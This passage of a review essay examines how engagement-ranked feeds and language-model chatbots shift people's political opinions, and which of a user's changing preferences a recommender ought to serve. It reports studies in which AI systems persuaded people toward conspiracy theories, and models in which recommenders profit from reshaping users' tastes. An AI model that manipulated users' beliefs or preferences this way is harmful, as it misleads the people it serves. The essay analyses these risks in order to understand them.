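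This study was an audit, not an experiment on feeds, because every participant rated tweets from both the engagement-ranked feed and the chronological one. It measured stated preferences and immediate feelings, but not lasting attitudes. Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship and more hostility towards the other side (by 0.24 each) than those in the chronological feed. Users said the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets to the political tweets in the chronological feed.

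Angry tweets were more common in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one, so users' choices of whom to follow cannot fully explain them. Milli and colleagues note that this difference does not by itself show that a feed exploits people's impulses, since users might want the angrier tweets and have no way to ask for them. The survey answers suggest that users did not want the angrier political tweets. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed.

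Milli and colleagues also reranked the collected tweets by how much each user said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, but it may have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's own politics. This would be harder on a working platform, which would have to predict users' answers rather than collect them for every tweet.

Stated preferences may not be the true ones. A survey gives people time to reflect, but they may also give answers that make them look good. If Ines says she does not want angry posts but reads them every evening, the site has conflicting evidence about what she prefers. The audit shows that this conflict is common enough to affect what a feed contains, but not which evidence the site should follow.

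### What short experiments can miss

Liu and colleagues say their experiments do not rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small groups of susceptible viewers. An earlier version of their work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), adds that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

Suppose a feed moves opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a week. By the usual statistical standards, detecting this after one week would take roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups, many more than took part in the YouTube experiments. If the weekly shifts added up, they would exceed a full standard deviation in two years, a very large change. But if people lost a fifth of the accumulated shift each week, the total would never exceed 0.05 standard deviations. A null result after one week is compatible with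 either outcome.

Experiments can also miss a change that affects everyone. Suppose a feed promotes angry posts, and politicians respond by writing more of them. People with chronological feeds would then see angrier politicians too, and so would people who learn about politics only from television. An experiment that assigns feeds to individuals might find no difference between the two groups, because both are exposed to the change. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the feed across whole regions or social networks that have little contact with one another.

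Recommenders can create a similar problem because they learn from many users at once. On the Chinese app, data from people who received the sleep reminder could have changed the control group's recommendations. Luo and colleagues note that this would make the measured effect too small, although they expect the error to be limited because only a tenth of users were in the campaign.

These gaps in the evidence do not show that slow or widespread shifts are happening. The same short experiments would also miss a slow shift towards moderation, or an early effect that disappears as people get bored. Someone who treats every null result as a sign of slower harm has a theory that no experiment could count against. Evidence for a slow shift would have to come from a result that might have turned out otherwise, such as an effect that grows with months of exposure or remains after exposure stops.

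Null results should also count as some evidence against slow shifts, because many of the ways a feed could change people over years would have some effect within weeks. The 23-minute sessions provide little such evidence. The seven-week experiment on X provides more, and the researchers found an effect on opinions about policy but none on affective polarisation.

### How the effects compare with the models

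The experiment on X allows a rough comparison with the model by Rossi and colleagues, in which a person's long-run opinion lies halfway between her initial opinion and the average position of the headlines she sees. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts by 2.5 percentage points. If liberal posts count as −1 and conservative posts as 1, the average position rises by 0.05, and the predicted rise in opinion is half of that, 0.025. Assuming that opinions on this scale have a standard deviation of 0.5, the predicted effect is 0.05 standard deviations.

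The measured effect was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21, so the prediction is low but not clearly wrong. The model uses only the number of posts on each side. If activists' posts are more persuasive than news organisations' posts, replacing news organisations' posts with activists' posts could have a larger effect than the model predicts.

The more dramatic models are harder to compare because their results depend on how strongly each item affects taste, which nobody has measured on a working platform. In the example based on the model by Dean and Morgenstern, a mild liking became almost complete devotion after 30 showings. The Chinese app serves a typical user about 400 videos a day. If tastes changed that fast, a feed could transform a user's taste in a single morning, so the real effect of each video is probably much smaller.

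The YouTube result does not count against their model. Under biased assimilation, a video that Ines dislikes moves her opinion further towards her own side, by as much as an opposite video that she likes. A balanced list would therefore make her opinion more extreme as quickly as a slanted one, so the model predicts no difference between the two groups. Testing the model would require comparing people who watch political videos with people who watch none.

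Many models also predict that people move further in the direction they already lean. Kalimeris and colleagues, for instance, suggest that people who repeatedly see objectionable videos might come to seek them out. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports such a prediction with a model and experiments in which rankings responded to hundreds of participants. On X, conservative content seemed to persuade Republicans and independents more than Democrats, as biased assimilation would suggest. But Democrats did not move noticeably to the left, although the algorithm also showed them more posts by liberal activists. Over the seven weeks of the study, the feed moved average opinion towards the side whose posts it favoured, rather than driving the two sides apart.

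## Experiments on predicting what will change a person's views

In the experiment on X, a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement shifted some users' opinions as a side effect. A recommender built to persuade would instead choose each article for its predicted effect on the reader's views. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, first with political messages and more recently with chatbots that argue for a position.

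### A forecast that nobody can check for one person

To check a forecast of liking, a site only has to wait until Ines rates the film. A forecast of persuasion is harder to check. Let Y(1) be her support for the congestion charge, from 0 to 100, if she reads an article about it, and Y(0) her support at the same moment if she does not. Her individual persuasion effect is

Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can observe the same person's views both with and without an attempt to persuade her. Comparing her answers before and after does not isolate the effect of the attempt, because answers also change for other reasons. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), some people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Their belief in the theory still fell by 1.4 points out of 100.

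Randomised trials avoid the problem for groups, because the non-readers' average is roughly what the readers' average would have been without the article. The difference between the two averages estimates the average persuasion effect, but not how the effect varies from person to person. Suppose support for the charge averages 54 among readers and 50 among non-readers. The article may have moved every reader 4 points towards the charge, or it may have moved 40% of them 10 points and the rest not at all. It may also have moved 70% of them 10 points towards the charge and 30% of them 10 points against it.

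To predict the effect on Ines, who drives, a recommender needs a separate estimate for drivers, which requires much more data. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an average effect of 4 points requires about 1,200 people by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a 4-point difference between the effects on two groups of equal size requires about 4,900 people.

Predicting someone's view after they read the article is also a poor substitute for predicting how much the article will change it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a cyclist's support will be 90 after reading the article and a driver's will be 40. If the cyclist's support would have been 90 without the article and the driver's 30, the article changes only the driver's view.

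A platform can still test such a system as a whole. It could show a random half of its users the articles the system picks for them, show the other half the one article that works best on average, and compare the two groups' views.

### How accurate targeting has to be

Microtargeting means choosing messages to suit each person's characteristics. Whether it helps depends on how often the system picks the right message.

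| | Effect on 60% of people | Effect on the other 40% | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 points | 2 points | 4.4 points |
| Message B | 2 points | 6 points | 3.6 points |

A campaign gains 4.4 points by sending everyone message A and 6 with perfect targeting. A system that picks the right message for 70% of the people in each group gains 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points, which achieves only a quarter of the possible improvement over sending everyone message A. A system that is right 60% of the time gains 4.4 points, the same as sending everyone message A, and a less accurate one does worse.

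How useful a system looks also depends on what it is compared with. The system that is right 60% of the time would look useful compared with messages picked at random, which would gain 4 points, or with deliberately mismatched ones, which would gain 2.

Targeting also requires people to differ in which message works best on them. If message A moves one group by 6 points and another by 3, while message B moves them by 5 and 2, the groups differ in how persuadable they are, but everyone should still get message A.

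### Tests of targeted messages

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) first measured how different kinds of people responded to a set of messages, then used the results to choose messages for new participants. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, more than 5,000 people received plain facts, a random message, the message that had done best overall, or a message chosen by age, gender and party. The comparison with the best overall message makes this a demanding test of targeting.

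Targeting outperformed the alternatives by 70% or more on average, but mainly on one of the two policies. That is a large gain, since even perfect targeting in the example above improves on message A by only 36%. However, targeting on one attribute gave as much advantage as targeting on several, according to David Rand, one of the researchers, quoted in MIT News.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4 to write political messages. Some participants read a message tailored to their own demographic and political attributes, some read one tailored to the wrong attributes, and some read an untargeted message meant to be as persuasive as possible. The table gives the percentage-point rise in support compared with a control group.

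| Issue | Correctly tailored | Untargeted | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The untargeted messages did significantly better than the correctly tailored ones on China and NATO, though the overall difference could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to use made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or may have reduced each group to a stereotype. Another possibility they raise is that the best argument on these issues is the same for most people.

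The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tappin and colleagues used measured responses to choose among existing messages, whereas the second study relied on GPT-4's predictions of what would appeal to someone of a given age or party. The second study is therefore better evidence against predicting from a profile than against targeting based on measured responses.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their AI-written messages and conversations mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat a single generic message. By contrast, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that people considered advertisements slightly but consistently more persuasive when they matched their personalities. This is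 weak evidence of actual persuasion, because in research cited by Druckman, such judgements were no better than chance at predicting which message would persuade more.

In the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain through conversations on 707 political issues. They personalised some conversations by giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, or by training it on data that also included age, party and other details. The typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of that, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

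One possible reason for the small gain is that a chatbot can learn about people as it talks to them. Once Ines says the charge would cost her too much, the chatbot can answer that objection, even without a profile of her. An article in a feed can't adapt this way, so prior information might be more useful to a recommender.

The same researchers also built something close to the proposed recommender. They trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would change. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. Software can therefore make useful predictions about which of several replies will persuade more. It seems to do this mostly by identifying replies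 that work on people in general.

### Why effects vary

Druckman sorts the causes of variation into four kinds: actors (who is speaking and who is listening), treatments (the topic, the message and the medium), outcomes (such as an attitude or an action) and settings (such as the timing and the presence of opponents). Studies that seem to contradict each other usually differ in several of these.

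He describes an attitude as a weighted sum, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where each v is the person's evaluation of one aspect of the thing and each w is that aspect's importance. The weights add up to 1. Suppose Ines rates the congestion charge −6 for its cost, +4 for its effect on traffic and +2 for its effect on buses, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her overall attitude is −3 + 1.2 + 0.4 = −1.4.

An article that raises Ines's rating of the effect on buses from +2 to +7 improves her attitude by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. The same article would add 3 points to the attitude of a neighbour who gives buses a weight of 0.6. An article could also change Ines's weights without changing any of her beliefs about the charge. If it led her to move a weight of 0.3 from cost to buses, her attitude would rise from −1.4 to +1.0.

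Targeting could work if the system knows what a person cares about, but it often disappoints because age and party reveal this only roughly. Druckman suggests that matching a message to the audience's goals may work better than addressing social groups. He cites a study by Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner in which messages aimed at particular groups tended not to persuade those groups and also put off other people.

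The effect of a message also depends on the topic. In research that Druckman reviews, a party's endorsement moved its supporters' opinions by 15% of the scale on auditing the Federal Reserve, but by only 1% on body cameras for police. What people have already heard matters too. Arguments about a proposed casino had no effect on one group of politically engaged people, apparently because they had already heard the economic case and made up their minds. A recommender that learned from last year's readers could therefore overestimate the effect of an article that has since become familiar.

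Measuring a different outcome can even reverse the result. Adam Levine and Reuben Kline found that warnings about health and food shortages increased support for clean energy policies. In a similar experiment, such warnings made people less likely to join a climate group, perhaps by reminding them of their own limited resources. A system trained to change survey answers could discourage the action its designers wanted.

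### How strong the effects are, and how long they last

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), seven recent language models persuaded people more than standard political campaign advertisements did, in experiments with 19,145 people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had prepared for the task and could win cash prizes. The table shows how far the AI and the people each moved opinion, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

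| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

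However, when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. A recommender that measured people's opinions right after they read an article would therefore mostly measure changes that will disappear.

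Firmly held beliefs can also change. Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it. Belief in these theories initially averaged about 80 out of 100. In their first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
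| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the person's stated reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. This is encouraging for recommendation, since a recommender can show Ines a well-chosen article but can't make her debate it.

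People in these studies were paid to take part in the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

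The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to it. But a recommender is in much the same position as the covert chatbot, since it can only place arguments among other things people came to see.

Few people may engage at all. One American firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that its more than 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign had led to over 35,000 conversations with voters, a rate of about 1.2%. If each text had gone to a different person and each conversation had moved opinion by 12.9 points, the average effect across all recipients would have been about 0.15 points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence so far that the large effects found in studies also occur outside them.

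### The case for showing people good counter-arguments

A recommender that predicts what will persuade Ines would look for strong arguments against her views. If she opposes the congestion charge because she thinks it will not shorten journeys, an article with good evidence that it does could correct her mistake.

The conspiracy experiments support this argument. Many participants had a false belief, and they responded mainly to evidence rather than to flattery or stories. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more, as one would expect if the conversations worked by giving people reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them.

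Good counter-arguments may also make people less sure of their views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that AI could increase it. Whether this reduction is an improvement depends on whether the person's original confidence was justified.

A score based on how far people's views move doesn't measure whether those views become more accurate. Suppose 90% of users accept a well-established scientific finding and 10% reject it. A misleading article would move those who accept it 8 points away from the finding, and a sound article would move those who reject it 10 points towards it. A recommender that shows each person the article predicted to move them most would get a high score, because it would move views by an average of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1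 × 10 = 8.2 points, but average belief in the finding would fall by 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2 points.

The score also gives the recommender no point at which to stop changing a person's views. Once an article has persuaded Ines to support the congestion charge, the largest change still available may be to turn her against it again. Because an article has no effect unless she opens it, the recommender would also have to multiply the predicted effect by the chance that she does. An article that openly challenges her view and would move her 8 points, but has a 5% chance of being opened, scores 0.4. An article with a reassuring headline that would move her only 2 points, but has a 40% chance of being opened, scores 0.8. The recommender would choose the second, so the score would favor disguising arguments.

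### Does persuasion favour the truth?

These problems would matter less if accurate arguments were usually more persuasive than inaccurate ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

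| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two versions, the chatbot was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, so a score for changing minds would have been almost the same for both. Users' feedback would not have exposed the problem either. In the first experiment, people the chatbot misled rated its arguments stronger and said they learned more new information from it than did people who heard the case against the theory.

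The instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead, and left the beneficial effect about the same. But checking individual facts is not enough, because a selection of true facts can support a false conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under that instruction, the case for the theory raised belief in it by about 5 points.

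Predicting who is persuadable does not solve the problem. The researchers found that trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of how easily a person's views changed, and that it predicted change in both directions. A recommender that learned to find persuadable readers would therefore find many of the same people whether its articles were true or false.

Optimising for persuasion can also unintentionally reduce accuracy. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used their predictive model to pick replies from openly available models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between a persuader's share of inaccurate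 claims and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Telling people what the system is for might help a little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect on all 60 political issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more. The similar warning in the conspiracy experiments had no detectable effect, but that test could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), advertisements matched to people's personalities kept their advantage despite a warning. A warning may also weaken sound arguments, not just bad ones.

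A more promising change would be to count only the part of a shift in belief that remains after a good rebuttal. After the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and an AI corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In a later experiment with newer models, corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for a theory but preserved the effect of arguing against one. A score based on beliefs after the correction would therefore have favoured the accurate side.

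This worked because the researchers could check which claims were false. Much of the disagreement about a congestion charge is about how to weigh drivers' costs against shorter bus journeys, which fact-checking can't settle. On such questions, the platform can show Ines a rebuttal making the other side's best case and see whether she keeps her new view, but it still has to decide who writes the rebuttal and when to ask for her final answer.

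## Which preferences to serve when preferences change

A year ago, Ines thought reality shows were a waste of an evening. The film site recommended them anyway, a few at a time, and she now watches one most nights, enjoys it and gives it four stars. Suppose a randomised test has established that the recommendations changed her preferences. The site still has to decide what to show her tonight, and the test can't settle that because her old preferences count against the shows and her new ones count in favour.

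The site could serve the preferences Ines had before, has now, will have later, or would endorse on reflection. If it had led her to opera instead, many people would think the new taste worth serving, even though her ratings would look the same. A standard based only on when she held a preference cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Earlier preferences

Someone who expects to be tempted has good reason to want her earlier preferences to prevail. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant gave in at once, it would be useless as a safeguard. Counting only original preferences also seems to remove the incentive to manipulate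 people, because a system gains nothing by changing a preference if the new one doesn't count.

The standard works badly when the change is an improvement. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned what he wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if he was about to question their value. They call this kind of result "reward lock-in".

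Serving earlier preferences can also change a person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become a poet, and he then finds he dislikes the life. By his new preferences, each further period as a poet scores −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his old ambition.

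### Present preferences

Ines is the one who will watch tonight's programme, so if she would enjoy a reality show, a site that hides it because of what she thought last year is overruling an adult about her own evening. Li and colleagues' benchmark of changing preferences also judges answers by what the user prefers now. In one question, a user is nervous the night before a debate. She used to find encouragement in stories but now prefers a step-by-step plan, so the benchmark counts the plan as the right answer and the story as a wrong one.

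It can be hard to tell what someone currently prefers. Jiang and colleagues point out that a burst of engagement may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest. But the standard has a problem even when the preference is clear, because people may have come to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster examined such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's lack of frustration is a poor reason to keep the grapes from him. Elster contrasted this unnoticed adjustment with deliberately shaping one's own desires. If the site stopped showing Ines foreign films and she gradually stopped wanting them, her contentment would not show that the site had chosen well.

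A system that maximises the sum of people's satisfaction at each step has the same incentive to change them as a recommender that maximises long-run engagement. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, converting him gives the highest total.

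### Later preferences

People often learn what they like by trying it, so a later self may be the better judge. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they value. Becoming a parent is the best-known example. Someone without children can ask parents about it, but she cannot know what it would be like for her.

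Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a similar idea to evaluate nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any. A recommender's ranking fits this description. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would judge herself better off afterwards, given full information and sound reasoning.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection that Paul and Sunstein raised in 2019. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers a childless life into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad he was nudged, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values he uses to judge it. In a version by Carroll and colleagues, Alice's assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied.

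Being glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor reason to make it, even when nobody manipulates anyone. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. If she did not wait, she would love that particular child and not wish for a different one, so she would be glad of her decision even though she ought to have waited.

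Asking people both before and after their preferences change would deal with these cases, since neither the man nor Deborah would approve beforehand. But this fails for another parent Pettigrew describes. The table gives the value each parent places on the two possible lives.

| Case | When | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
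| Unhappy parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting. Yet adopting leaves him with a life he values at 12, when he could have kept one he valued at 120.

### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew proposes treating a decision as one that a person makes on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. The person gives each self a weight and takes the weighted average of their values. With three-quarters of the weight on the present self and one-quarter on the future one, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for the unhappy parent. A childless life scores 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the happy parent, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 and a childless life scores 12, so the government may nudge him to adopt, provided that parenthood also scores higher under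 the weights he uses afterwards.

That second result should worry anyone who wants to apply the method to recommenders. The happy parent's future self values parenthood so highly that any weight above one-thirtieth is enough to outweigh his present self's preferences. A site that could turn Ines into a fanatical viewer of reality shows could justify doing so in the same way. Pettigrew's approach offers some protection, because people may give little weight to a future self they do not recognise, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. But a site would have to know those weights and have a common scale for comparing the two selves' values.

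Many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew uses the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Whether to nudge her towards the higher amount depends on how much she cares about her retired self. Her past choices and what she says about her future may provide evidence of this, but if she has never thought about it, there may be no answer. The same is probably true of how much weight Ines gives to her future taste in films.

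People sometimes change their own preferences on purpose. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people as adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. In simplified form, a person who is thinking of adopting a new worldview gives the life that goes with it this value:

(1 − λ) × its value under the new worldview + λ × its value under the present one

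Bernheim and colleagues describe a person with a lower λ as having greater mindset flexibility. Suppose Ines values her usual evenings at 6. She would value evenings at the opera at 2 with her present outlook and at 9 as an opera lover. If λ, the weight on her present outlook, is 0.3, becoming an opera lover scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. That is more than 6, so she changes. If λ is 0.6, it scores only 4.8, and she stays as she is. Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that a person will keep her own worldview whenever λ is high enough, provided no other worldview values her present way of life as highly as her own does.

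The theory describes how people might choose their preferences, but it does not establish which ones a recommender should serve. It suggests that some shifts are a person's own choice, even if a recommender supplied the material. It also allows for subtler influence. A site that offered hundreds of reality shows and hardly any opera would make one outlook more rewarding than the other, and Ines might then knowingly choose the convenient one.

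### Preferences on reflection

Reflection seems to give sensible answers where the other standards fail. With good evidence and time to think, Bob would probably reject the conspiracy theories, and Alice might confirm her rule about unhealthy food. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction for moral preferences. An AI system should follow a change that leaves someone with well-formed preferences, but it might disregard one that occurs because she has stopped considering all the information in front of her.

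Someone has to define good reflection, which is difficult. Pettigrew notes that theorists disagree about whether it is irrational to care much less about one's future than one's present. If it is, a reflective saver would pay the £200. If it isn't, she might not. Franklin and colleagues add that choosing the usual conditions, such as calm, full information and plenty of time, already involves a judgment about which preferences should count. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

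Transformative experiences are a hard case for this standard too. Before adopting, the happy parent cannot learn by reflection what it is like to love his child. Afterwards he knows, but he reflects with changed values. The standard still needs a rule about when the person should reflect.

### The price of avoiding the choice

Carroll and colleagues examined whether a designer could avoid choosing which of a person's selves to serve. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system takes actions that change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the results. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. So last year's Ines and this year's Ines can give the same evening of television different scores.

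They compared eight objectives, including versions of the standards above and the natural shifts used in their earlier work. Each objective either rewarded influence that seemed undesirable in some example or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing. Planning over a shorter period did not solve the problem either, since a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the user's trust later.

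One of the objectives was their own proposal for influence that is "unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The site may recommend a Danish crime series that would score +3 under Ines's preferences from last year and +5 under this year's, but not a reality show that would score −4 and +8. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone qualifies.

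Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can restrict a system to help that all of a person's selves would accept, which may leave it doing very little, or they can make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable and risk harm when they are wrong. More data would not remove the trade-off, because it arises even if designers know every preference and how each one would change. Better mathematics would not remove it either, because Bob's numbers could also fit a case where the influence seems welcome, as in the comparison of reality shows with opera.

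The cautious option is more practical for an assistant that acts only when someone asks than for a feed. A feed has to put something at the top, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define, and say that designers should then be especially careful about influence. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

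### Asking people what they want to want

Another approach is to ask users which changes they would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that this is the only way to separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. If Ines likes reality shows but wishes she didn't, the site should be wary of strengthening that taste. Conversely, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as to stop missing out on dishes that contain them. A recipe site that introduced mushrooms gradually would be doing this person a favour.

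Ashton and Franklin therefore hold that blocking all preference change is wrong, because people often consent to it. They criticise penalising a recommender for shifting users' preferences away from those a random feed would produce, because the penalty ignores whether users wanted the change. They suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item might change their preferences and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show Ines its inference that she likes 1970s musicals and let her correct it.

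This would work only if meta-preferences were more reliable than the preferences they govern. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are at least more stable. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it seldom changes her wish to be healthy. But they accept that a serious illness can alter meta-preferences, and that a recommender might aim to alter them too. A feed full of cheerful posts about watching television all night could persuade Ines that she has nothing to feel guilty about. She would then consent to more reality shows, and the site would appear to be respecting her wishes.

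People may also construct meta-preferences when asked about them. According to Franklin and colleagues, people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, social surroundings and how the issue is presented. Ines might say yes if the site offers to "broaden your taste" and no if it offers to "show you things you don't like yet". A site could test this by randomly varying the wording and asking again months later. If the answers depended heavily on the wording, they would be weak evidence of consent.

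Meta-preferences can therefore also be constructed or influenced, although they may be less exposed to this than ordinary preferences. A site could reduce the risk of influence by asking new members about their meta-preferences before showing them anything. But if it held Ines to her answers for years, it would again be serving earlier preferences, with the same danger of lock-in. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely wishes she enjoyed documentaries may not want to spend her evenings watching them.

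### Limiting how far a recommender can move someone

Instead of deciding which changes are good, designers could limit their size. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule of this kind and call it bounded influence. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have with the recommender and the preferences she would be expected to have on a baseline path. The distance between them at time t is the gap, Δ(t). The rule sets two limits:

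Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here δ is the cap per step and B is the total budget. For example, suppose Ines's liking for reality shows is measured on a ten-point scale and would stay the same under the baseline. The cap is 2 points and the budget is 10.

| Week | Gap (gradual, lasting change) | Total so far | Gap (sudden, temporary change) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
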